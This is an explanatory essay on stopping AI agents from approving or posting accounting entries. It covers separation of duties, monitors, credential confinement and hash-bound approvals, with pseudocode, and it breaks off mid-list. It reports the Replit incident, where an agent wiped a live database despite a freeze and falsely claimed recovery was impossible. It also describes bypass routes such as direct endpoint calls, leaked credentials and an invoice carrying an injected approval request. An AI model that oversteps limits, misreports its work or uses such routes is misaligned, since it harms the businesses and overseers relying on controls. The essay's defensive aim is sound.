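# Barring AI agents from approving changes to financial records

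## How a change reaches the books and who can send it

A business prepares its financial statements from its ledger, the record of its transactions. For a long time, changes to the ledger came either from people at keyboards or from programs with one fixed job, such as loading the day's card sales. Now they also come from AI agents, software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other programs. Agents draft entries, invoices and reports inside accounting systems, and companies that use them have to decide whether an agent may also approve and publish what it has drafted. The answer depends partly on bookkeeping and partly on how a computer system identifies who sent a request.

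Vendors already sell agents that prepare accounting work for approval. SAP's *Accounting Accruals Agent* uses past entries and the company's accounting policies to calculate amounts and fill in a list of journal entries for an accountant to review and confirm. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* includes a "month-end closer" that runs the closing checklist, prepares journal entries and produces reports, either alongside an analyst or unattended. Microsoft's Payables Agent prepares supplier invoices for a person to approve, according to ITWeb. In each case the vendor expects a person to sign off, which is a weaker safeguard than a system that blocks the agent from signing off itself.

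### One accrual, from draft to published accounts

Take a company closing its books for March. Its lawyers did about $48,000 of work during the month and have not yet sent a bill. The cost belongs to March, when the lawyers did the work, so the company records an accrual: an expense it has incurred but has neither paid nor received an invoice for. Numeric's *How to Book Accrued Expenses Journal Entry* uses the same case with $1,000 of fees. The company makes the change through a journal entry, which is one balanced set of debits and credits:

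| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Legal fees expense | $48,000 | |
| Accrued expenses (a liability) | | $48,000 |

The debit adds $48,000 to March's expenses and lowers its profit before tax by the same amount. The credit adds $48,000 to what the company owes. If nobody makes the entry, profit comes out too high and liabilities too low, as AccountingCoach shows with a $3,000 repair bill.

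The entry goes through four stages. First, an agent drafts it by looking up the lawyers' estimate and their earlier bills, filling in the accounts and the amount, and submitting the result. The ledger has not changed yet, so a bad draft wastes only the time needed to fix or delete it.

Next the controller, the accountant in charge of the company's books, approves it. NetSuite, an Oracle accounting system, has a setting that holds an entry until someone with the right permission approves it, according to NetSuite's *Journal Entry Approval Overview*. In Sage Intacct, a competing system, approval is optional and each company chooses which journals need it, according to Sage Intacct's *Journal entry approval overview*, so a company that has never turned approval on has no approval step to restrict.

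Then the system posts the entry, which changes the balances in the ledger. NetSuite's *Journal Entries* defines a posting transaction the same way. Sage Intacct's *Approval history for journal entries* lists "approved" and "posted" as separate states. But in Applied Systems' software for insurance agencies, an approved entry affects the balances and nobody can edit it afterwards (*Journal Entry Approval Process*), so anyone who can approve an entry there can, in effect, post it.

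Last, the company publishes its management accounts, the monthly figures that go to directors and department heads and often to the bank as well.

Mistakes are fairly easy to fix before publication. The controller can send a draft back, and a NetSuite user can withdraw an approval by clearing a box on the record. After posting, a later entry can correct the balances, and for an accrual the company plans that entry from the start. AccountingCoach's *Definition of Reversal of Accrued Expense* describes how a reversing entry on the first day of the next period removes the accrued amount, so that the expense isn't counted twice when the real invoice comes in. Here the system would debit accrued expenses and credit legal fees by $48,000 on April 1, so April's legal fees start at minus $48,000. If the lawyers' March bill comes to $50,500, recording it leaves $2,500 in April, the amount by which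 the estimate fell short.

An error affects the accounts through the same arithmetic. Suppose the lawyers had estimated $84,000 and the agent swapped the digits, entering $48,000. Someone notices on April 3, while March is still open, and posts another $36,000 to the same two accounts. The ledger is now right, and it shows both entries. If the company had already closed March, the missing $36,000 would be recorded in April unless someone reopened March, and both months' profits would be wrong by that amount in opposite directions.

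A later entry cannot change accounts that the company has already published. If they went out with $48,000 in them, the directors have read a profit that is $36,000 too high. The bank may have used that profit to test whether the company still meets the terms of its loan, and a manager may have collected a bonus on it. The company can send out corrected accounts, but it cannot undo what readers did in the meantime. Correcting the books does not recover cash either. NetSuite tells users to detach any linked payment before they withdraw an approval, but doing so leaves the money in the supplier's bank account.

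### Who can send the request

Each stage starts with a request, a message to the accounting system to create an entry, approve it or release a report. The system attributes the request to a principal, an identity on its list that belongs to a person, an agent or a service. An administrator gives each principal a role, a named set of permissions that determines what the principal may do. A clerk's role might allow drafting entries, while the controller's might also allow approving them.

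A program usually shows what it is allowed to do by presenting a digital credential called a token. The common "bearer" type works like a hotel key card, which opens the door for whoever holds it. Any program that obtains a copy of the token can use it until it expires or someone cancels it.

Four kinds of caller matter for the $48,000 accrual.

- A person at a screen. The controller logs in, opens the entry and clicks "approve", and the system attributes the click to the controller.
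- A script with a service key. This is ordinary software with fixed instructions, such as a nightly job that loads payroll. The system attributes its requests to a service account. Microsoft calls such accounts service principals in Entra, its identity system, and designed them for long-lived services with a known owner.
- An agent with its own token. Microsoft describes autonomous agents that run in the background under their own identity and not under a human user's. The accounting system can then see that an agent is asking, provided that somebody registered it as one.
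- An agent using a person's login through a tool client, the program through which a model calls another system's functions. The controller connects an AI assistant to the accounting system and logs in once. From then on the assistant sends requests with a token issued in the controller's name.

The last of these causes most of the trouble because requests from the assistant and the controller can reach the accounting system under the same name unless the token distinguishes them. Microsoft explains that an Entra token can name the user as its subject and the agent as its "actor", so a system that reads both fields can identify who delegated the work and what carried it out.

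Many assistants connect to accounting systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for linking language models to outside data and functions. The host is the application that contains the model, the client is a connector inside the host, and the server is the service that offers the data and functions. In the running example, the host is the assistant on the controller's computer, and the server provides access to the ledger and might offer a function such as "create journal entry". NetSuite, which has adopted MCP, supplies a standard set of tools and lets customers build more, so what an agent can do there depends partly on what each customer has built. NetSuite uses "AI clients" for all the AI systems that connect this way, whether they assist a person or act alone, because the industry has not settled on names.

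Under *Authorization* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, a client that connects without a token is refused and directed to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens. A browser window opens, and the user logs in and agrees. The client then receives an access token and attaches it to every later request. The user is therefore present when the connection begins but need not be present for anything the agent does afterwards, including approving a change if the server offers that function. The specification also allows clients to act on their own behalf, with no user. Authorization is optional in MCP, and a client that talks to a server on the same machine typically uses credentials from that machine's settings.

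### Separation of duties, and the two kinds of control

Long before AI agents, bookkeepers had a rule that whoever prepares a change may not also approve it. The rule is called separation of duties, though auditors often write "segregation of duties". The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) gives the example of one employee holding the key to the supply room while another keeps the record of what is in it. According to the guide, the rule helps because two people are less likely to collude than one person is to misbehave alone, and because two people are less likely to make the same mistake.

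Both reasons assume that the two are independent of each other, which is harder to assume when agents are involved. Irina Berkon, finance chief of the blockchain company Metallicus, said in CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority* that several agents do not necessarily provide independent oversight if they share the same permissions or vulnerabilities. The problem is greatest for small teams, which have few people to check one another's work. Garner Health has nearly 750 employees but four people in accounting, and its finance chief, Jake Shuster, said that Claude, Anthropic's model, generates work ranging from bank reconciliations to the monthly close.

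Accounting systems enforce the rule to different degrees. Under the NetSuite setting described above, a user with approval permission can approve their own entries. Sage Intacct makes this optional, and its *Field descriptions* list a box labelled "Submitter can approve own entries". Applied Systems lets users approve only what others have submitted.

If an agent has the controller's login and access to an approval function, NetSuite under that setting would let it draft the $48,000 accrual and then approve it. The system would record one authorised person doing two permitted things. Applied Systems' rule would block that sequence because the same user drafted and approved the entry. It would not block an agent that drafted under a clerk's login and approved under the controller's, because the rule compares user names and the two logins have different ones.

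Separation of duties is usually a preventive control, which stops an improper change before it takes effect. A detective control finds the change afterward. The Center for Audit Quality gives examples of both. Barring the employee who initiates a supplier's payment from also signing the cheque is a preventive control, while comparing the cash balance in the company's books with the bank's records and investigating any differences is a detective one. *AS 2201*, the internal control standard from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, notes that effective control often includes both.

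The controller's approval of the accrual before posting is a preventive control, and comparing the $48,000 with the lawyers' invoice a few weeks later is a detective control. The main difference is timing, according to *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) writes for federal agencies. How well a detective control works depends on how promptly errors are corrected, and the deadline is the publication of the accounts. If the company releases its March accounts on April 8, a review of posted entries on April 5 comes too late to keep an error out of the ledger but soon enough to keep it out of the accounts. A review on April 12 would find the error only after it had been published.

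### Three positions on the agent's authority

Finance chiefs who want a person involved differ on how much human approval to require. Kenneth Paqvalén of Aptitude Software, which sells accounting technology, told CFO Upside that he would want a human approval step for AI-prepared journals before considering anything more autonomous. Berkon would keep human approval or several independent authorizations mandatory for large or unusual payments, which leaves some room for small, routine payments to go through without them. Neither asked for the software to make it impossible for an agent to approve.

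There are three main positions on what the accounting system itself should do:

- Refuse software callers outright, so that only a request attributed to a person can approve or publish a change (human-only approval).
- Let the agent act, log everything it does, and rely on people to find bad changes and reverse them.
- Let the agent approve within limits that a person has set in advance, such as accruals under $5,000 for known suppliers until the end of the quarter.

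People who hold these positions disagree on three questions. Can the system tell a person from an agent when the agent may be using the person's token? Does the refusal cover every route to the published figures, including file imports and any spreadsheet someone uses to build the directors' report? And does the person who approves changes catch errors, so that a controller would stop an entry of $48,000 that should have been $84,000?

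## The case for making approval impossible for software

Finance chiefs who want a person to approve AI-prepared journals cite accountability. Kenneth Paqvalén of Aptitude Software told CFO Upside that if AI produces a wrong number, "it's still my name on the financial statements, not the AI vendor's." Someone in that position wants to see an entry while it can still be stopped. Irina Berkon of Metallicus said that an AI system might prepare or start a payment request, but that this shouldn't automatically give it the authority to approve the payment and carry it out. Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, pointed to auditors, who need to be able to find out whether the right approvals took place.

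PYMNTS, a news outlet that covers payments, considers an AI agent's authority a bigger risk than invented figures, because an agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments can do serious damage without exceeding its permissions. PYMNTS reports that finance chiefs are moving approval out of the AI system and tying each authorization to an exact amount, recipient and account, so that the agent can't alter the payment afterwards. Paqvalén likewise wants controls built into the accounting process and "not left to a prompt". The argument for going further, and having the system refuse any approval from software, is that a signature is supposed to mean that a person accepted the figures, and without the refusal they could be released without that acceptance.

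*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument from an engineering perspective about agents that take irreversible actions, such as publishing an article or merging a change into shared code. Before agents, the person who approved a merge typically also carried it out from their own login session. Now an agent may hold the credential while a person reviews the change elsewhere, so the merge can go ahead without the review. The paper argues that logs don't solve this because they "do not authorize the next action". A log entry recording that Alice approved something also doesn't identify the version she approved. In the paper's own design, a separate component checks the approval before the action runs, but it also accepts decisions made by preset rules. The argument therefore supports checking beforehand more strongly than it supports reserving the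 decision for people.

### What a log leaves possible

The difference between refusing and logging is easier to see if we treat the accounting system as a sequence of events. One such sequence is a run. Here is a run involving the March accounts, in which the lawyers' estimate was $84,000 and the agent at first swapped the digits:

1. The agent drafts version 1 of the accounts, with legal fees of $48,000.
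2. The controller approves version 1.
3. The agent corrects the legal fees to $84,000, which makes version 2.
4. The agent publishes version 2.

Human-only approval is meant to ensure that nothing is published unless a person has already approved the same content. Formally, for every event publish(*c*) in a run, where *c* is some exact content, there must be an earlier event approve(*p*, *c*) in which *p* is a person. The run above breaks this rule at step 4 even though version 2 has the right figure, because the rule requires a person's approval whether or not the figures are correct. The same rule with "post" in place of "publish" would protect the ledger.

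A system that enforces the rule refuses the request at step 4, so version 2 never goes out, and the system can produce only runs that obey the rule. A system that only keeps a log lets step 4 happen and records it, so runs that break the rule are still possible. An auditor who reads a perfect log the next morning may know exactly what happened, but by then the bank has accounts that nobody approved.

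Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call the idea that good records might replace prevention "compromise recording". They compare it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in, but only by damaging the cabinet, so the owner finds out. That may be enough if the owner can make the stolen information worthless, as an army can by changing a leaked plan. Computer systems rarely relied on this approach, they wrote, because a break-in usually does no physical damage and a clever attacker can erase any other traces, including the records. A company can address the problem of erased records by keeping its logs where the agent can't edit them. Undoing the harm is harder, since readers may already have acted on the accounts.

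### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor watches a program's steps as they happen and stops any step that would break a rule. Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell, proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions, and the publishing rule meets all three.

First, we can check the publishing rule on each run by itself, by reading through the run and looking for an approval before each publication. Some other rules require comparing runs. For example, "Nobody can work out an employee's salary from the published totals" depends on what the totals would have been if the salary had been different.

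Second, once a run has broken the rule, nothing later can repair the violation. If the controller approves version 2 an hour after it went out, it still went out without prior approval. A monitor couldn't enforce a rule that allowed later correction, because at the time of a violation there is no way to tell whether anyone will correct it before the run ends.

The third condition is that a violation must show up after a finite number of steps. Here it shows up at the publish event.

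Schneider calls rules of this kind safety properties, meaning rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". Basin et al. (2012), summarizing Schneider's result, give access rules that depend on earlier events as one example, and the publishing rule is one of these.

A monitor can enforce this by keeping a list of approved content. When a person approves *c*, the monitor adds *c* to the list. When a request to publish *c* arrives, the monitor crosses *c* off and lets the request through if *c* is on the list, and otherwise refuses. Crossing off the approval matters most for posting, where one approval of the $48,000 accrual could otherwise cover two identical entries and put $96,000 of legal fees into March. An approval that covers one exact version and works only once is called a bound approval.

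The monitor checks this before every publication, so the rule holds on every run, including runs that nobody thought to test. Schneider's monitor shuts down a program that tries to break the rule, which would be inconvenient during a monthly close. But Schneider points out that replacing the forbidden step with an acceptable one makes no material difference, so an accounting system can return an error and let the agent continue drafting.

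A monitor also has to be able to stop the event that would break a rule, so it can't enforce deadlines. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource, which no monitor can enforce because it can't stop time from passing. A rule that the March accounts go out by April 8 is unenforceable for the same reason. Human-only approval can prevent unapproved accounts from going out, but it can't ensure that anyone approves them, and if the controller is ill that week they will be late.

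A monitor cannot check whether the approver understood the entry, because it has access only to the events the accounting system receives. A controller might compare the draft with the lawyers' estimate before approving it, or click "approve" while talking on the phone. The system receives the same draft, approve and publish events in both cases, so the monitor must treat them alike.

The company could also record whether the controller opened the estimate and for how long, and require both, but the controller could comply without reading it. A monitor that can't enforce a rule exactly can sometimes enforce a stricter rule that implies it, and Schneider notes that mechanisms for controlling the flow of information work this way. But here, any sequence of clicks that ends in an approval could come from someone who didn't understand the entry, so the only stricter rule that would prevent such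 approvals is one that blocks every publication.

### A short proof and its assumptions

The monitor is useless if the agent can go around it. The usual remedy is credential confinement, which means keeping the credential for the final action inside the component that checks approvals, where the agent can't get at it. Call that component the checker. The publishing rule then follows from six assumptions:

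1. The published accounts change only when the publishing service receives a request carrying the publishing credential.
2. Only the checker holds that credential, and nobody can forge it.
3. The checker sends a publish request only for content on its list of approvals, and crosses the approval off when it does.
4. An approval gets onto the list only when a person puts it there.
5. Each approval identifies one exact version, and the publishing service releases that version unaltered.
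6. The agent can change neither the checker nor its list.

Suppose version *c* of the accounts has been published. The publishing service received a request with the credential (assumption 1), and that request came from the checker (assumption 2). At the time, *c* was on the checker's list (assumption 3). A person had put it there (assumption 4) and had approved exactly what readers received (assumption 5). Assumption 6 ensures that assumptions 3 and 4 stay true while the agent is running. So a person approved the content of every published version before it was published.

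The proof doesn't depend on how capable the agent is or what it is trying to do. I think this is most of the position's appeal, because a company can rely on the result without predicting how a language model will behave.

The assumptions are less safe with a more capable agent, which may be better at finding a flaw in the checker or a copy of the credential on somebody's laptop.

Assumption 2 already fails in many setups. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's credentials, which an agent could use to bypass the check. Their guarantee holds only if whoever deploys the agent confines it. It also requires the checking components to be honest, since an attacker who takes over any one of them defeats the whole scheme. If both conditions hold, an attacker who takes over the agent can hold up a publication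 but can't forge an approval.

Assumption 1 is harder to meet than it seems. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. Whoever writes the rule has to find every way the system can send a message, and there may be many, some of them deep inside the system. A finance team likewise has to find every way a figure can reach the directors or the bank. Assumption 4 requires the system to tell a person from an agent. None of the assumptions requires the controller to be right, so the proof holds even if the controller approves $48,000 without looking.

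### Earlier versions of the idea

The checker is a small, specialized reference monitor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out this concept for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study's main concern was a malicious user with a legitimate account. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The study required that nobody can tamper with the monitor, that it always runs, and that it is small enough to analyze and test completely.

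The study checked GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, against these requirements. GCOS III suspended its memory checks whenever the operating system itself was acting for a user, so the mechanism didn't always run. Counting the whole operating system as the mechanism would make it 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too many to test completely. An accounting system with thousands of functions would also be too large to test fully, which is an argument for putting the approval check in a small, separate component.

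Anderson's panel also had little faith in testing a system by trying to break in, because if the testers fail, the system's security is still unknown. Much the same applies to an agent that has behaved well in a trial. But the reference monitor, as the study acknowledges, depends on positive identification of every user at all times.

Saltzer and Schroeder drew on experience to write a set of design principles, which they offered as warnings and not as absolute rules. One is fail-safe defaults, which means refusing access unless there is a reason to allow it. An approval check could either refuse any caller that the system recognizes as an agent or accept only callers that the system has established are people. If someone connects a new agent and forgets to register it, the first check lets it approve entries, perhaps for months before anyone notices, while the second refuses it. The second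 check will also make mistakes, such as locking out a controller with a new phone, but the controller will complain within minutes.

Another of their principles, separation of privilege, favors locks that need two keys, as bank safe-deposit boxes often do. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. With human-only approval, the person's decision is one key, the checker's credential is the other, and the agent has neither.

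David Clark and David Wilson argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) that military systems were mostly designed to keep secrets, whereas businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error in their records. In the Clark–Wilson model, users can change protected data only through certified procedures that leave it in a valid state, much as a journal entry keeps debits equal to credits. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and the list must respect separation of duties. Such a list could allow an AI agent to draft entries but not approve them.

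Clark and Wilson also required a log detailed enough to reconstruct every change, so they treated the log as an addition to prevention. They separated the rules a computer can enforce from the things people must certify, such as whether a procedure does what it should. This distinction is similar to the one between a person approving a change and understanding it.

The last of these older ideas explains why a list of permissions can fail even when every program on it works as intended. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write usage statistics to its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. When a user gave the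 name of the billing file, the operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and no way to keep them apart. An assistant with the controller's login is in a similar position. If a supplier's invoice contains the sentence "this has been agreed, please approve", an assistant that complied would be using the controller's authority to carry out the supplier's request. Hardy also observes that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody else gave the compiler an extra permission. A company could make the same mistake by connecting an assistant that can only draft entries, then adding an approval function to the server a year later.

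Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. A capability is the power to perform one action, held only by whoever has the right credential. The compiler would have one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file couldn't supply one. Similarly, an agent with a capability to create drafts but none to approve them can't approve an entry, however persuasive the invoice is.

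### Why an instruction to the agent is not enough

Telling the agent not to approve or publish anything without permission would take much less work. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, tried something similar in July 2025 while building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent also had a file of instructions to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. SaaStr wrote that it had given eleven warnings in capital letters.

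An AI agent used by SaaStr ran a command that wiped the company's live database despite an instruction to freeze changes, Fortune (2025) reported. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent could wipe it because it had direct access to it, and SaaStr had not realized that the same database was used for development. As the lecture slides in UT Austin's *Authorization you build* point out, the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had working credentials.

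Some of the story comes from the agent's answers to Lemkin's questions, which are poor evidence. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" doesn't establish why it ran the command. It also told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible, but he then restored it. The recovery supports people who would rather log changes and reverse the bad ones, although the agent's false claim could have discouraged Lemkin from trying.

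Models have improved a great deal since then, but *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) found that instructing models to seek approval still did not reliably stop dangerous actions. At the volumes accounting systems handle, even an agent that rarely disobeyed would eventually make an unapproved entry. Suppose an agent ignores the instruction once in every 10,000 entries, and a company makes 2,000 entries a month. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one unapproved entry in a year is about 91 percent. Most such entries would probably be harmless, but the company couldn't tell its auditors that a person had approved every entry.

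An instruction makes a bad run less likely but still possible. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that mechanisms for preventing mistakes are useful but offer little protection if a user can deliberately bypass them. A few days after the deletion, Lemkin complained that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in applications like Replit, according to a press report held by the AI Incident Database.

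Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". Fortune reported that the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data, and started work on a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss changes. Separating the databases is the measure closest to human-only approval, because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it, regardless of its instructions.

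## How a server refuses an agent's approval, step by step

An agent could get an unapproved entry into the ledger by calling the approval function itself, posing as a person, using a credential someone left within reach, changing an entry after the controller has approved it, or writing to the database directly. Blocking all of these takes seven layers of protection, most of which need only a few lines of code or a change of settings.

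Suppose a staff accountant asks an agent to draft the $48,000 accrual for the lawyers' work, and the controller is supposed to approve it. The agent has its own token and sends its requests to the accounting system's server, the program that decides whether to carry them out.

### Establishing who is calling

In the first layer, the server determines at login whether the principal is a person, an agent or a service. It looks up the account that the credential belongs to, reads which kind an administrator registered it as, and stores the result in its own records. Later requests refer back to that login. The server ignores anything they contain about the caller's kind, because an agent could write "caller type: person" in a request.

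This works only if the agent has its own account. In security guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity with a named owner and a documented purpose, and warns against sharing secrets between agents. An agent using the controller's login would pass as a person in every later check, unless passkeys or delegated tokens let the server tell the two apart.

The second layer is the agent's tool list, which should have no approve function. A model is unlikely to approve something by accident if its list contains only "create draft" and "read entry". But the approve function is still on the server. When the controller clicks "approve", the browser sends a request to a server address called the approval endpoint. An agent that can run commands or make web requests could send the same request, perhaps after finding the address in the vendor's public documentation.

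Leaving the approval function off an agent's tool list only hides it. Microsoft also recommends a curated tool list, but it wants every downstream service to recheck the caller's roles and scope on each call, because a service that relies on another service's check becomes the weakest point.

That recheck is the third layer. The approval endpoint follows the principle of fail-safe defaults and refuses every caller not identified as a person. This matters most in older software. A company that adds a "kind" field to a ten-year-old accounting system will have hundreds of accounts where the field is blank, some of them belonging to forgotten scripts. None of these accounts can approve an entry until an administrator has reviewed the account. The same applies to any new kind of account that a software update introduces.

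A request can be valid and still fail this test. UT Austin's lecture slides distinguish four checks a server should make: whether it can read the request, whether the things named in it exist, whether this caller may request this effect, and whether a person has accepted this exact effect. The agent's request to approve the accrual would pass the first two checks and fail the third.

The slides also recommend that a refusal include the reason and a proposed next step. An agent that receives only "error" may keep trying variations, but a message such as "entry 1047 is waiting for a person to approve it" gives it something useful to tell the staff accountant.

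### Keeping the credential away from the agent

The endpoint's refusal does little to protect the records if the agent can post entries without using the endpoint. In many accounting systems, a separate service posts entries and accepts requests from any program with the right credential. If that credential is in a settings file on the machine where the agent runs, the agent can read the file and call the posting service directly.

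The fourth layer, credential confinement, keeps the credential only in the checker. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe three ways to do this, which a company can combine. A trusted component can create a short-lived token for one transaction and one version of the content, and give it only to the checker. The company can set up its network so that the agent's programs can't reach the posting service, and a proxy forwards requests only after checking the approval. Or the agent can run in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, where it can't access the credential and has a single function for asking the checker to act.

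The sensible choice depends on who runs the accounting system. The vendor of a cloud product runs the checker on its own machines, and confinement mostly means never giving outside programs a posting credential. A company that hosts its own system has more to look for, such as an old month-end script with the posting password written into it.

### Tying the approval to one exact entry

The first four layers stop the agent from approving or posting by itself, but it could still wait for the controller to approve a harmless entry and then change that entry. The fifth layer prevents this by making each approval a bound approval.

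The usual method relies on a hash, a short string calculated from some content. The same content always gives the same hash, and with a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody has a practical way to find two entries that share one. When the controller approves the accrual, the server calculates the entry's hash and stores it with the approval. At posting, the checker recalculates the hash from the entry as it now stands, and the two hashes don't match if anyone has changed a digit.

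The company has to decide what the hash covers. If it covers only the total, the agent could move the $48,000 from legal fees to repairs after approval without changing the hash. The hash should cover every line with its account and amount, the date, the currency, the company whose books these are, and the supporting documents. For the management accounts, it should cover the finished file the directors will receive.

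Writing the same fields in a different order would also change the hash. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a proposed internet standard, avoids this by putting every action into one standard form before hashing it. If the system stores amounts as text, "48000" and "48000.00" would still give different hashes, but that mismatch would cause an unnecessary refusal, not a bad posting.

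An approval also needs a time limit. Without one, the controller's unused approval from March could still let the accrual into the books in May, long after the lawyers' real bill had arrived. UT Austin's sample code and Schrock's example both allow fifteen minutes. That's enough if posting follows immediately, but a company that approves its accounts in the afternoon and sends them out the next morning would need longer.

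The server gives the approval a random number, called a nonce, and marks the number as used when the entry posts, so the approval works only once.

The checker has to recheck relevant facts outside the entry just before posting. Somebody may have closed March or changed the approval rules since the controller clicked "approve". Schrock includes a hash of the rules in what the approver signs, so if a company decides at noon that accruals over $40,000 need two approvers, a single approval from 11:55 is no longer valid for this accrual.

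An agent can also defeat the hash if it writes the summary shown on the approval screen. The controller might read "$48,000" while approving an entry for $84,000. Schrock requires the approver's software to build the display from the same data that goes into the hash. Because checking the signature afterward can't prove that the software did this, the draft also has an optional way to record what was on the screen.

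### The database and the person behind the agent

An entry's status is usually one field in a database. Any program with general permission to write to that database can change "draft" to "posted" with a single command, without running any of the earlier checks. In the sixth layer, the database allows only the checker's account to write "posted". Any other account that tries, including those used by the rest of the accounting system, gets an error. Schrock likewise treats a check at the system of record as the strongest arrangement, and a check only in the software in front of it as weaker.

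Database administrators can still change the permissions, so a company has to limit and log what they do. Readers can also get figures from sources that don't use this field, such as a spreadsheet.

Many systems automatically post an entry reversing an accrual on the first day of the next month. Under this restriction, the database would reject that entry, because no person approves it and the controller's approval of the accrual doesn't cover it. The company would then count the same legal fees twice, in March through the accrual and in April through the lawyers' bill. The simplest fix is to have the controller approve the reversal along with the accrual and have the checker post both together, with the accrual dated March 31 and the reversal dated April 1.

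The seventh layer prevents the staff accountant who told the agent to draft the accrual from approving it. Otherwise, one person could choose the figure and accept it, while the records would suggest separation of duties by listing the agent as preparer and the accountant as approver. The server therefore lists whoever instructed the agent as a preparer, alongside the agent, and refuses approval from anyone on that list. Schrock's draft bars the initiator of an action from approving it, but the initiator is typically the agent, so a company that applied the rule only to the agent would still let the staff accountant approve.

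It isn't always obvious who set an agent to work. If an agent runs every night, nobody asked for any particular entry. The company could treat the person who scheduled the agent, or the agent's named owner, as the one who set it to work. But if the controller set up the agent for the whole department, the controller could then never approve its entries, so it would be better to name an owner who doesn't approve entries. A business with one bookkeeper would need the business owner or an outside accountant to approve the agent's entries.

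The same rule applies to corrections. A controller who changes the amount on the approval screen becomes a preparer, so somebody else must approve the result. The controller can avoid this by sending the draft back with a comment, but that adds another round of review.

### The checks as code

In simplified form, the server's side looks like this:

```
log_in(credential):
    account = account_for(credential)
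    session.user = account.id
    session.kind = account.kind          # person, agent, service or blank
    session.started_by = account.task_owner   # blank for people

save_draft(session, entry):
    if entry.status == "posted":         refuse "already posted"
    entry.version += 1
    entry.preparers += session.user, session.started_by

approve(session, entry, reviewed_hash):
    if session.kind != "person":         refuse "only a person can approve"
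    if session.user in entry.preparers:  refuse "preparers cannot approve"
    if hash(entry) != reviewed_hash:     refuse "changed since you opened it"
    return approval(hash(entry), session.user, 15 minutes, unused)

post(entry, approval):                   # runs inside the checker
    in one database transaction:
        if approval.used:                refuse "approval already used"
        if approval.expired:             refuse "approval expired"
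        if hash(entry) != approval.hash: refuse "changed since approval"
        approval.used = true
        entry.status = "posted"          # only the checker may write this
```

Anyone, including the agent, may call `post`, because the call does nothing without a valid approval. The hash covers the version number as well as the figures. The server fills in `started_by` from its own record of who started the agent's task, because the agent could supply the wrong name.

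`post` runs its steps in a single database transaction, so either all of them happen or none do. Without the transaction, two simultaneous requests could both pass the check that the approval is unused, and both would post.

A transaction can't cover an action outside the database, such as sending the accounts to the bank. If the connection fails halfway, the checker may not know whether the bank received them. Bindschaedler and colleagues have the checker try again with an identifier calculated from the approval record, so that the receiving system can recognize a repeat. This works only if the receiving system checks for repeats. Sending a bank the same accounts twice is probably harmless, but if a payment to a supplier goes through twice, the company has overpaid.

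### Five calls on the $48,000 accrual

Here the agent has swapped the digits of an $84,000 estimate and notices its mistake only after the controller has approved the entry.

| Call | Server's answer |
|---|---|
| 10:00. The agent submits a draft for $48,000. | Accepted as entry 1047, version 1. The preparers are the agent and the staff accountant. |
| 10:01. The agent calls the approval endpoint for entry 1047. | Refused: only a person can approve. The entry is still a draft. |
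| 10:20. The controller opens the entry and approves it. | Accepted. Approval 88 covers version 1 and expires at 10:35. |
| 10:25. The agent changes the amount to $84,000. | Accepted as a draft, version 2. The server reports that it needs a new approval. |
| 10:26. The agent presents approval 88 again and asks the checker to post the entry. | Refused: the entry has changed since approval. |

In the last refusal, the server blocks the correct figure because the controller has approved only $48,000. The entry waits until the controller approves version 2, or until morning if the controller has gone home.

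If the agent had asked to post at 10:21, before it noticed the mistake, the server would have recorded $48,000 in the ledger with the controller's approval.

If the agent changed the amount back to $48,000 at 10:28, the figures would again match the ones the controller approved. The old approval still wouldn't work, because the entry would now be version 3. A company could leave the version number out of the hash and accept the approval in this case. That would save the controller a click but make the entry's history harder for an auditor to follow.

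### Guarded commits

Bindschaedler and colleagues work out a similar check in more detail for any agent action that is hard to undo. Their design keeps approvals in an append-only record, to which the system can add lines but in which nobody can alter old ones. The component holding the credential carries out an action only if four conditions hold:

1. The steps that the job actually went through include the kind of approval that the plan requires on that path. Suppose accruals above $25,000 go to the controller and smaller ones to a senior accountant. A senior accountant's approval then wouldn't cover the $48,000 entry. The language model never reports its own path. A trusted component does, or the checker reconstructs the path from signed records of each step.
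2. The decision was made under the same version of the approval policy, and the same state of the approval record, that the system fixed when the job began.
3. The content about to go out has the hash that the approver accepted. An approver may edit the content, in which case the record contains hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result can go out.
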